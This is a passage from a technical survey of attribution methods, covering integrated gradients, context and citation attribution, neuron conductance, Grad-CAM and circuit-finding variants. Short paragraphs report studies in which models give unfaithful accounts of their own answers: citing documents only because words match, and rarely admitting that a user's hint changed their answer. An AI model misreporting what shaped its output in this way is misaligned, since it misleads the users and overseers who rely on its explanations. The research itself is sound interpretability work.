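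Nguyen compared scoring both the prompt and the generated tokens with scoring only the prompt while holding the generated tokens fixed. The prompt tokens ranked differently in the two settings. The rank correlation was 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order, and the top five prompt tokens overlapped by 56% on average. Nguyen concludes that the ranking depends on whether the generated tokens are eligible for scores. But the experiment also fixed those tokens, and that must have caused the new order, because removing their scores alone would have left the order of the prompt tokens unchanged.

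The choice of score had a similar effect. For the same generated token, the rank correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. Log-probability and probability can produce different rankings under IG even though one always rises with the other. At any single point, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, which doesn't change the ranking. But IG adds up gradients along a path, and the probability changes along the way, so using it as the score gives more weight to the parts of the path where the token is already likely. Some of the reordering may also be numerical error, because IG was unstable on this model.

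### Frozen experts and completeness

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces an ordinary transformer's MLP block with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. As IG moves from the reference to the actual input, the router may switch experts and make the output jump. IG cannot account for a jump because it only adds up slopes. For example, if a function is 0 below x = 0.5 and 1 above it, its slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so IG gives x a score of 0 although the output has risen by 1.

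Nguyen measured the resulting failure of completeness on 60 of the questions. The table gives the median gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the logit, as a percentage of that change. In the frozen condition, the router kept the experts it had selected for the actual input.

| Steps along the path | Router free to switch | Router frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

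With the router free, the gap was 56% at 20 steps, so more steps did not reliably reduce it. Freezing the router reduced the gap on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200. In small trials on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B, the gaps were also large and erratic with the router free, and freezing it changed them substantially.

Freezing the choice of experts narrows the gap, but the scores then describe a model that always uses the same experts, so they leave out any influence the input has through that choice. Explaining why the router chose those experts requires a different calculation.

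Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds in no fixed order. This leaves no natural "next token" to explain. Researchers can instead explain an intermediate state or the final text, and can also score the rounds themselves. IG replays the order in which Steerling filled the blanks during generation, so that order stays fixed, much like a frozen router. The gap generally shrank with more steps, reaching 13% at 2,048 steps in the version trained to follow instructions. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the generation process.

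The rankings had some value despite poor completeness. Nguyen removed or restored tokens in order of their scores and recorded the effect on the target. The IG order did better than random orders for 91% of targets with removal and 78% with restoration, and these results were only weakly related to the size of the completeness gap. Nguyen concludes that the rankings are correct, which is too strong, since a ranking can be better than random and still contain many errors.

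Nguyen points out that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to IG on OLMoE, because IG is incomplete there. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the scores are reliable forecasts, which is no reason to trust them more.

These results come from one attribution method, mostly on two models, with short answers to 120 of the 3,610 questions in the validation set. The percentages may be very different for long reasoning or for other methods. The general argument needs less evidence, since the small network shows that fixing one input can change the score of another. The contract does not determine which question a user should ask, and Nguyen leaves that choice to the application.

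### Tools that look like rivals

Several tools attribute generated text to its inputs. Nguyen argues that they answer different questions, so two of them can give conflicting results without either being wrong.

ContextCite scores the parts of a context, such as the sentences of an article a user has supplied. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this task context attribution. Like LIME, ContextCite removes parts of the input at random, in this case sentences, and uses the weights of a fitted linear model as scores. The linear model predicts the log-odds of the original response, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the language model would still give that response with those sentences removed. ContextCite fits the linear model with LASSO, which pushes most weights to zero, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in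 Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, and 32 runs were enough to identify the two that mattered most. Users can also select one statement within the response, in which case ContextCite keeps the earlier part of the response unchanged.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, criticise methods that add up only the prompt's direct influence on each generated token. Their method, CAGE, also counts the influence that passes through earlier generated tokens. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, a and b. For the first generated token, 90% of the score comes from a and 10% from b. For the second, 70% comes from the first generated token, 10% from a and 20% from b. If we count only direct influence, b matters more than a for the second token. CAGE splits the 70% between a and b in the first token's proportions, so a gets 0.10 + 0.70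 × 0.90 = 0.73 and b gets 0.27.

This calculation sets negative scores to zero and assumes that shares of influence multiply along each route. Walker and Ewetz therefore present it as a simplified account of influence between tokens and do not claim to describe the model's internal computation. They report average improvements of up to 40% on faithfulness tests. Nguyen lists earlier generated tokens among CAGE's eligible features, but CAGE assigns final scores only to prompt tokens.

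Inseq, like Captum, is a software library that offers many attribution methods. Nguyen groups the two together as tools that typically explain the log-probability of the next token and score both the prompt and the generated text. Their documentation and code show a more complicated picture:

| Tool | Default quantity to explain | What receives scores | Earlier generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
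| Inseq, for models that continue a single text | Probability of the next token | Prompt and generated tokens | Receive scores |
| Captum | Log-probability of each output token and of the whole output | Prompt only | Stay in the input without scores |
| ContextCite | Log-odds of the response or a selected statement | Parts of the context | Stay fixed |
| CAGE | Depends on the underlying method | Prompt tokens | Pass influence back to the prompt |

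For translation models that read the source text in a separate part of the network, Inseq scores only the source text unless the user asks for more. For gradient methods, Captum calculates scores for the earlier output tokens and then discards them. A user who switched libraries could therefore unknowingly change which tokens receive scores and which target those scores explain.

The choice of output matters too. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and the model predicts that he enjoys golf, hiking and cooking. The city's attribution scores are 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These nearly cancel, so a single score for all three hobbies would suggest that the city hardly mattered.

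Sometimes researchers want to score the generated text itself. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) measures how parts of that reasoning affect the probability of later parts. In such studies, high scores for the model's own text are a finding about its reasoning and involve no fallacy.

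### Attribution as citation

People who work on search and question answering often use "attribution" to mean a source's support for a statement. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned this into a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, with the statement "According to P, s".

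In Rashkin and colleagues' main example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers that he was 25. According to a Wikipedia passage, Harrison was born in February 1943 and the album came out in November 1968. The answer passes the test because a reader can work out his age from these dates, even though the passage doesn't state it. Judging this requires only the statement, its context and the passage, with no measurement of the model, so the result would be the same if a person had written the answer. Passing the test doesn't establish that the answer is true, because Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other tests.

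In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023), Worledge, Shen and colleagues call "attribution" an overloaded term and distinguish two kinds. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution identifies sources that caused the model to produce it. Their contributive sources are training examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later applied the term "contributive" to their method ContextCite, which attributes a model's output to parts of its context.

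A source can support a sentence without having caused it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe a model that answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites a document containing that sentence. The model may have learned the fact in training and added the citation because the document matched its answer. In that case, the citation is correct but misleading about where the answer came from. A passage can also cause a statement it doesn't support, as when a model misreads it and says something false. Contributive attribution should then identify the passage as a cause, while corroborative attribution may find no source that supports the statement.

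To test how models choose citations, Wallat and colleagues copied short phrases from a model's answers into other documents and ran the model again. Command R+, which was trained to answer with citations, cited the altered document 57% of the time when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time when it was random. These rates cover only answers that repeated the original phrase.

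Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found lower rates with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model cited the altered document for 9% to 15% of statements on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on one based on web pages. In one case, it had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words from this answer to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. The two studies used different models, phrases and scoring rules, so the difference in rates is hard to interpret. Both show that matching words can lead a model to cite a document, but not whether the article originally cited had influenced the answer. Testing that would require removing or changing the article.

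Even removing text can give a misleading result if the model has already learned the information in it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, 2026) describe a passage of software documentation that correctly says a command works in a certain version. If the model can give the same answer without the passage, the passage may get a score near zero. That score correctly measures the effect of removing the text, but a user who discarded low-scoring passages would lose the evidence needed to check the answer.

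Asking the model what it used is not a reliable alternative. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) calls a model's statements about what it used "self-attribution", a sense unrelated to Nguyen's fallacy, and tests them with questions in which the user suggests an answer. When the suggestion had changed the model's answer, nine of eleven leading models acknowledged its influence only 1% to 31% of the time.

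## Does "neuron attribution" score the neuron or the inputs to it?

The methods so far all explain a model's output by scoring its inputs. A hidden neuron, such as GoogLeNet's floppy-ear detector, can either receive a score itself or be the target, meaning that the inputs are scored to explain its activation. Researchers use "neuron attribution" for both.

### One phrase, two directions

Captum's "neuron attribution" scores the inputs by their contribution to a single neuron. The methods that score neurons by their contribution to the output are called "layer attribution". The first group is named after its target, while the second is named after what receives the scores. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, describe most methods in both groups as slight modifications of the library's primary attribution methods.

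Two pages of the Captum library's documentation, *Neuron Attribution* and *Layer Attribution*, use the same example classifier for colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel. Neuron attribution returns 3,072 scores for whichever neuron the user selects, one per input number. Layer attribution on the first hidden layer returns 12,288 scores, one for each of the layer's 12 × 32 × 32 neurons.

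Researchers who study language models often use "neuron attribution" to mean scoring the neuron, the opposite of Captum's usage. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, define it as identifying neurons that "significantly influence the model's predictions". To find neurons related to hate speech in GPT-2 Large, they average the model's final-layer vectors over 2,000 hateful sentences and feed the average into the model as a single embedding. They then switch off one neuron at a time and score each by the total change, ignoring signs, in the log-probabilities of a list of hate-related words.

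Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, also give scores to neurons. They looked for neurons that help BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to recall facts. For the prompt "The capital of Ireland is \_\_", the target is the probability of "Dublin". Each MLP neuron at the position of the blank gets the score

Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

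where w̄ is the neuron's activation on this prompt and P is the probability of the right answer. This is integrated gradients (IG) with a neuron in place of an input, and it is one of several ways to apply IG to hidden units. Dai and colleagues kept only high-scoring neurons that recurred across differently worded prompts for the same fact, which left about four neurons per fact. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When they instead chose neurons for being highly active, the same changes lowered the probability by 1.5% and 1.3%.

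These scores show which neurons matter for "Dublin" but not what activates them. Dai and colleagues tested that separately by measuring the neurons' average activation on web texts collected for each fact. It was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer masked), 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject, and −0.018 on random texts. This test shows which kinds of text activate the neurons, but it doesn't score individual words.

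*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) and *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) likewise score neurons by their contribution to the model's prediction. A guide for LXT, another software library, calls this task *latent feature attribution*. The TruLens library avoids the ambiguity with its *attribution parameterization*, which specifies two points in the network, one that receives the scores and a later one that supplies the quantity to explain.

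### Conductance

One measure connects the inputs, the hidden neurons and the output in a single calculation. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, start from the IG scores of the inputs and calculate how much of each score passes through a given hidden neuron. They call this amount the neuron's conductance. For input i and neuron h, it is

Cond_i(h) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h × ∂h/∂x_i dα

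The slope ∂h/∂x_i measures how the neuron responds to input x_i, and ∂F/∂h measures how the output responds to the neuron. Both vary along the straight line from the reference to the actual input. Summing the result over all inputs gives the neuron's total conductance.

In the small network, nothing reaches the output until α passes 0.5. After that, ∂F/∂h1 equals h2, which is α, and ∂F/∂h2 equals h1, which is 2α − 1. Both inputs raise h1 at a rate of one for one, while only x1 affects h2. Integrating from 0.5 to 1 gives four flows:

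| | Through h1 | Through h2 | Input's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From x1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| From x2 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Neuron's total | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The row totals are the IG scores of the two inputs, and the column totals are the scores of the two neurons. The inputs contribute equally through h1, so x1 scores higher only because of the 0.25 that passes through h2.

Both sets of totals add up to 1, the rise in F. Conductance is complete because the chain rule splits each input's slope into one part per neuron:

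∂F/∂x_i = Σ_j ∂F/∂h_j × ∂h_j/∂x_i

The conductances of a layer's neurons are guaranteed to add up to the change in the output only if every route from the inputs to the output passes through that layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around each MLP block, so the conductances of one block's neurons may not add up to the change. In a network without such bypasses, each layer accounts for the whole change, so adding up scores from two layers would count it twice.

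### Why conductance is a path integral over the hidden layer

The formula for conductance needs the slope of every neuron with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this so slow that they limited one experiment to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that total conductance can be calculated without those slopes. The proof starts from the definition:

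Cond(h) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h × ∂h/∂x_i dα

Along the straight route, input i has the value x′_i + α(x_i − x′_i). The difference x_i − x′_i is therefore the rate at which the input changes with α, which we can write as dx_i/dα. Moving this rate and the sum inside the integral gives

Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h × [ Σ_i ∂h/∂x_i × dx_i/dα ] dα

By the chain rule, the sum in brackets is dh/dα, the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes along the route. So

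Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h × dh/dα dα

The individual inputs no longer appear in the result, which is a path integral over the activations of the hidden layer. The path is the one those activations follow as the input moves in a straight line, and it is often not straight itself. In the small network, h1 stays at 0 while h2 climbs to 0.5, and then h1 rises twice as fast as h2. For h1 the integral is ∫ α × 2 dα from 0.5 to 1, which is 0.75. For h2 it is ∫ (2α − 1) × 1 dα over the same range, which is 0.25. These values match the column totals in the table of flows.

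Software approximates the integral with a sum over n steps:

Cond(h) ≈ Σ_k ∂F/∂h at step k × (h at step k − h at step k − 1)

For h1, four steps give 0.875 and a hundred give 0.755. The calculation takes about as long as ordinary IG, and Captum uses it to compute layer conductance.

### Two methods called Neuron Integrated Gradients

Shrikumar and colleagues named their formula Neuron Integrated Gradients. Captum uses the same name for a method that runs IG with the selected neuron as the output. For h1 in the small network, their formula gives one score, 0.75, the neuron's share of the rise in F. Captum's method gives 0.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, the inputs' shares of the rise in h1. These shares would not change if h1 had no effect on F.

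Captum also offers neuron conductance, which returns one column of the table of flows. Captum lists it under neuron attribution because the user selects a neuron and the method scores the inputs. However, the user also selects a model output, and the scores are shares of the change in that output. Neuron conductance therefore doesn't fit Captum's definition of neuron attribution, in which the target is the neuron's activation.

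| Name in Captum | Target | Result for h1 | Result for h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron integrated gradients | The neuron's activation | x1: 0.5, x2: 0.5 | x1: 1, x2: 0 |
| Neuron conductance | F, by way of the neuron | x1: 0.375, x2: 0.375 | x1: 0.25, x2: 0 |
| Layer conductance (Neuron Integrated Gradients in Shrikumar and colleagues) | F | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In this network, neuron integrated gradients and neuron conductance divide the credit between the inputs in the same proportions, but in other networks the proportions can differ. One example has a neuron h = min(x1, 0.5) + max(0, x2 − 0.5) and an output F = max(0, h − 0.5), with both inputs rising from 0 to 1. The first half of the rise in h comes from x1 and the rest from x2, so Captum's neuron integrated gradients gives each input 0.5. But F responds only after h has passed 0.5, when only x2 is raising h, so neuron conductance is 0 for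 x1 and 0.5 for x2.

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) use "Neuron Integrated Gradients" in its original sense in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*. They rank MLP neurons and attention heads by their importance to a model's prediction of whether a document is relevant to a query. Captum uses the same name for a method that scores inputs, so readers who looked it up there could mistake these rankings for scores of words in the query or document. To run the paper's basic calculation in Captum, they would need layer conductance.

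Vast and colleagues also break down the scores by part of the input, such as the query and the document. The target is still the prediction, so this isn't neuron-to-input attribution, although it looks similar. A neuron in BERT has a separate activation at each token's position, and the breakdown shows at which positions those activations mattered to the prediction, but not which words caused them. In later layers, a neuron's activation at a query word may depend heavily on the document, because attention heads have moved information between the two.

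### Does conductance find the neurons that matter?

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on GoogLeNet and on a smaller network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Both consist largely of filters. A filter in an image network applies the same weights at every position and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Dhamdhere and colleagues scored each filter by adding up the conductances of its neurons.

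They compared conductance with three other measures: the activation itself, the gradient multiplied by the activation, and internal influence, which is the average slope of the output with respect to the neuron along the route. For 100 inputs to each network, they switched off filters one at a time and recorded the change in the output. The table gives the average correlation between that change and each measure.

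| Measure | Image network | Review network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Activation did badly because a strongly active neuron may push the output up, push it down or have no effect on it. Captum still includes activation among its layer attribution methods, although activation scores are the same whichever output the user wants to explain. Gradient × activation did better than conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result because switching off one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient, so the test favours measures based on the gradient at the actual input.

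In another test on the image network, they switched off several filters together. When they started with the filters that had the highest conductance, the predicted label changed after an average of 3.7 filters, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label for only 5 images.

They also used each measure to select a few filters, then trained a simple classifier on those filters alone to distinguish five kinds of image. Over four such tasks, five filters chosen by conductance gave 69% accuracy, compared with 57% for gradient × activation, 49% for internal influence and 47% for activation. With twenty filters, conductance gave 88% and gradient × activation 84%, but each task had only about a hundred test images, so this gap is weak evidence. The test also measures how much information a filter carries about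 the class, and a filter can carry information that the original network hardly uses.

Conductance also showed that nearly all the filters in the review network contributed to either positive or negative judgements, but not both. Three filters had high conductance for the words "not good" in "this is not good". Among about 4,000 other sentences, those with high conductance for these filters often contained a negation or a qualification, such as "if not memorable", though there were some errors.

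### The dispute over internal influence

Internal influence comes from Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They define it as the average slope of the target with respect to a neuron over a chosen distribution of inputs P:

Influence(h) = ∫ ∂F/∂h × P(x) dx

The distribution can be a single image, all images of a class, or points on the path from a reference input to the input being explained. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the path version, which Captum also implements. Unlike conductance, this version omits the factor dh/dα, so the score doesn't depend on how much the neuron's activation changes along the path.

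As a result, internal influence depends on the scale of a neuron's activation. In the small network, it is 0.5 for h1 and 0.25 for h2. If we multiply the activation of h1 by ten and divide by ten in the next step, F stays the same for every input. The conductance of h1 also stays at 0.75, but its internal influence drops to 0.05, a fifth of the score for h2.

The sign of internal influence can also differ from that of the neuron's contribution. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a network in which a hidden neuron computes −x and the output copies it. When x rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The neuron's conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1 because that measure omits how the neuron responds to x. They say missing factors of this kind cause the negative correlation in the review network.

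Leino and colleagues reply that attribution is the amount of the target that is due to a neuron, while influence is the target's sensitivity to that neuron. As a measure of sensitivity, +1 is correct, because raising the neuron would raise the output. They see no reason why a measure of influence should satisfy completeness, and suggest that the two kinds of measure may suit different purposes. This is the same dispute as the one over gradients and IG, applied to neurons instead of inputs. The objection holds if we read internal influence as a neuron's contribution to one prediction, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did in their tests.

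Leino and colleagues mainly wanted to find concepts that a network uses across a whole class of images. They measured each neuron's influence in VGG16, an image classifier, across all images of a class, and then kept only the most influential of the 4,096 neurons in one layer. They call the reduced network an "expert" if it recognises more of the class than the full network with similar precision. The table shows the share of the class's images that each version recognised. No version applied the label to an image of another class.

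| Class | Full network | Neurons chosen by influence | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 14% | 71% | 21% |
| Bonnet | 62% | 92% | 77% |
| Park bench | 52% | 71% | 63% |
| Sloth bear | 36% | 75% | 44% |
| Pelican | 65% | 95% | 79% |

The best experts used less than a quarter of the layer's neurons. Leino and colleagues tried many combinations of size and kept the one that recognised the most images, which may make the results look better than they should. But the activation column also shows the best result for that measure, so this selection is less likely to explain the advantage of influence over activation.

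Their pictures combine both directions of neuron attribution. To explain why VGG16 labelled an image "sports car" and not "convertible", they took the difference between the two class scores as the target and found the hidden units that most influenced it. They then took each unit's activation as the target and measured how much the pixels influenced it. For the most influential unit, this highlighted the car's hard top. The picture shows only the pixels that affected that unit, so it omits any influence on the class scores that didn't pass through the unit.

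### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM also produces a picture over the input from scores for a hidden layer, but it never calculates the influence of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually apply it to the last layer of filters in an image network. Let A^k_ij be the activation of filter k at position (i, j), and y the logit of the class to explain. The first step averages the slope of y over all Z positions in each feature map:

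a_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

Selvaraju and colleagues call these averages "neuron importance weights", although each weight belongs to a whole feature map. The next step uses them to combine the maps at each position, and a ReLU removes negative totals:

L_ij = ReLU( Σ_k a_k × A^k_ij )

Suppose a layer has two filters, with weights of 2 and −1 for "dog". A position where their activations are 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A position where they are 0 and 4 gets −4, which the ReLU turns into 0. (Captum's version keeps negative totals unless the user asks for the ReLU.)

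Grad-CAM therefore scores positions in a hidden layer, and Captum classes it as layer attribution. In VGG networks it produces a grid of 14 × 14 scores. To display the grid over a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, software enlarges it so that each score covers a patch of roughly 16 × 16 pixels. This works because the filters preserve the layout of the image, so the top left of the grid corresponds to the top left of the photograph. But the activation at one position usually depends on a much larger area than its patch, and Grad-CAM doesn't calculate which pixels in that area produced it.

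The maps are still useful for locating objects. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the highlighted regions and compared them with the objects' true positions in a standard test. Grad-CAM got 56.5% wrong, compared with 61.1% for a method based on pixel gradients. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlighted the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer", while guided backpropagation, a modified pixel gradient, gave nearly the same picture for both. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation scores to add detail, such as the cat's stripes. Captum classes it as primary attribution.

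## Why do versions of integrated gradients score the same neuron differently?

Conductance is only one way to extend integrated gradients (IG) to hidden neurons. Sundararajan and colleagues defined IG only for inputs. Because a hidden neuron's activation depends on the inputs, a researcher can either change the inputs and let the activation change with them, or hold the inputs fixed and set the activation directly. Different groups made different choices, so their formulas can give the same neuron different scores for the same prediction and reference.

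### The formulas side by side

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compare some of these versions. The table puts their formulas into one notation and adds a version from Captum. Here h is the neuron's activation, Δh is the total change in h between the reference and the actual input, and α runs from 0 to 1 in every integral.

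| Version | Formula | What moves | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | ∫ ∂F/∂h × dh/dα dα | The inputs, with every neuron responding | Nothing |
| IG-inputs | Δh × ∫ ∂F/∂h dα | The inputs, with every neuron responding | Nothing |
| IG-activations | Δh × ∫ ∂F/∂h dα | One neuron's activation | The inputs and the other neurons in the layer |
| Layer Integrated Gradients | Δh × ∫ ∂F/∂h dα | All the activations in the layer, in a straight line | The inputs |
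| Activation change × gradient | Δh × ∂F/∂h | Nothing | Everything, at the actual input |

Three of the versions have the same formula in the second column but measure the slope ∂F/∂h in different places. Only conductance has the activation change inside the integral, so it multiplies each slope by the change in the neuron's activation at that point. The others integrate the slopes first, then multiply by the total change in activation.

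*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced IG-inputs, defining it for connections between components. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced IG-activations. Both names come from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour. The name Layer Integrated Gradients comes from Captum. The last version is better known in language-model research as attribution patching.

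On the small network, with (0, 0) as the reference and (1, 1) as the actual input, the five versions give four different pairs of scores:

| Version | h1 | h2 | Sum | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | How much of the rise in F passed through this neuron as the inputs rose? |
| IG-inputs | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | How much would have passed through it if its activation had risen at a steady rate? |
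| IG-activations | 1 | 1 | 2 | How far would F fall if this neuron alone went back to its reference value? |
| Layer Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | How much would each neuron add if the whole layer had risen in a straight line? |
| Activation change × gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | What would the neuron's change account for if the present slope had held throughout? |

### Conductance and IG-inputs

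Both of these versions move the inputs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so they measure the same slopes. The slope of F with respect to h1 equals h2, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. Conductance counts only the second half of the route, when h1 is rising and the slope averages 0.75. IG-inputs averages the slope over the whole route, including the half when h1 is off, which gives 0.5.

The two versions give h2 the same score because its activation rises at a constant rate, so it doesn't matter whether the change in activation is inside or outside the integral. That score is 0.25, the average value of h1 along the route.

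Conductance minus IG-inputs is exactly the covariance, along the route, between the slope ∂F/∂h and the speed dh/dα. IG-inputs therefore scores a neuron too low if the neuron moves fastest where the output is most responsive to it, as h1 does, and too high in the opposite case. These errors need not cancel between neurons, so IG-inputs isn't complete. In the small network, it leaves a quarter of the rise in F unexplained.

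IG-inputs is also the path version of internal influence multiplied by Δh. This factor removes the score's dependence on the neuron's scale and corrects the sign in Dhamdhere and colleagues' example, but the score still doesn't reflect how the neuron's activation changes along the path.

### IG-activations and Layer Integrated Gradients

IG-activations keeps the model on the actual input and moves a single neuron from its reference value to its actual one. For h1, this means holding h2 at 1 while h1 rises from 0 to 1. F then equals h1, the slope is 1 throughout and the score is 1. The same reasoning gives 1 for h2. With enough steps, this calculation always gives the change in F from resetting that one neuron, because adding up the slopes along a path recovers the total change when nothing else moves. It is therefore a removal score, and the sum of 2 has the same cause as it did when the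 two inputs were removed one at a time. (Marks and colleagues subtract in the other direction, so their formula would give −1 for each neuron.)

In that case, a researcher could reset the neuron and run the model once instead of using IG. But a language model has a great many neurons, and one gradient calculation gives slopes for all of them. Marks and colleagues note that their method can handle any number of units at once, provided that none depends on another. Hanna and colleagues describe going through the model one sublayer at a time, with a fixed number of runs for each.

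Using a fixed number of runs per sublayer moves all its units together, which changes the scores. The neurons h1 and h2 don't depend on each other, but F multiplies them, so the slope for one depends on the value of the other. If both rise from 0 to 1 together, each slope averages 0.5, and each neuron scores 0.5. Giving every neuron its own set of runs would restore the scores of 1, but would take more computation than resetting each neuron directly. The version of IG-activations that is fast enough to be useful is therefore a different method from the formula of Arora, Wu and colleagues, which moves only one neuron. The fast version is Captum's Layer Integrated Gradients.

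Layer Integrated Gradients treats the hidden layer as if it were the input to the rest of the network. Like conductance, it is complete here, but it follows a different path. As the inputs rise, the pair (h1, h2) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5) and then to (1, 1). Layer Integrated Gradients takes the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), passing through (0.5, 0.5), a combination that never occurs on the inputs' route. It uses only the endpoints of that route, so the fact that h1 switched on late doesn't affect the scores. Since F = h1 × h2 is symmetric in h1 and h2, each neuron gets half the credit.

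In a transformer, the inputs stay at their actual values, so the information that bypasses the layer through the residual stream also stays unchanged. The scores therefore add up to the effect of resetting the whole layer, which may be smaller or larger than the full change in output between the reference and the actual input.

### One slope, and a few steps

The version that needs the least compute multiplies the activation change by a single gradient, and its scores depend heavily on where one takes that gradient. At the actual input, both slopes are 1 and both neurons score 1. At the reference, both activations are 0, so both slopes are 0 and both neurons score 0.

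The gradient at the actual input can also be uninformative. Researchers sometimes use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the target. It measures how far the altered model's predictions have moved from the normal ones. On the unaltered model it is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero for every neuron. IG-inputs doesn't rely on this gradient alone because it also takes gradients at blends of the two inputs, and Hanna and colleagues give this as one of its advantages.

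They use only five blends, and with so few the numerical error can be larger than the difference between the formulas. Five equal steps on the small network, ending at the actual input, give:

| | h1 | h2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, five steps | 0.84 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| IG-inputs, five steps | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

Someone who compared these sums with the true rise of 1 would conclude that IG-inputs is the complete method. If the five points started at the reference and stopped one step short of the actual input, IG-inputs would give 0.4 and 0.16.

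With a single step, the score depends on which end of the path the gradient is taken at. Hanna and colleagues state that their method with one step is the same as attribution patching, which follows from their formula because the one point is the actual input. Arora, Wu and colleagues note that the benchmark's one-step version takes the gradient at the other input instead. On the small network, one end gives scores of 1 and the other gives scores of 0. Some printed formulas also omit the division by the number of steps. With ten steps, this makes every score ten times too large but doesn't change the ranking.

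### Do the differences matter in real models?

Arora and colleagues object to IG-inputs in both papers. *Language Model Circuits* calls its path integral "misspecified", and *Matryoshka Attribution* calls the benchmark's formula for single components "technically mathematically incorrect" and gives conductance as the correct one. The criticism is fair if the aim is to extend IG to hidden units, because IG-inputs loses completeness. Hanna and colleagues instead wanted to find circuits, small sets of components and connections that account for a behaviour, and they judged their method by whether those circuits reproduced the behaviour.

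*Matryoshka Attribution* also contains the best evidence that the error is often harmless. Arora, Acharya and colleagues find that IG-inputs and conductance "seem to strongly agree" on the benchmark's tasks. They suggest that activations in transformer language models change by similar amounts at each step as the input moves. This would explain the agreement, but the covariance formula shows that the two versions also agree if the slope hardly changes along the route, or if slope and speed vary independently.

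The benchmark favours agreement between the versions because its reference is usually a prompt very similar to the actual one. In one task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the reference might replace the second "John" with another name. Hanna and colleagues suspect that such pairs produce similar activations, and that this may be why five steps are enough, far fewer than IG on inputs usually needs. Most functions are close to straight lines over a short distance, and all five versions give the same scores on a straight line.

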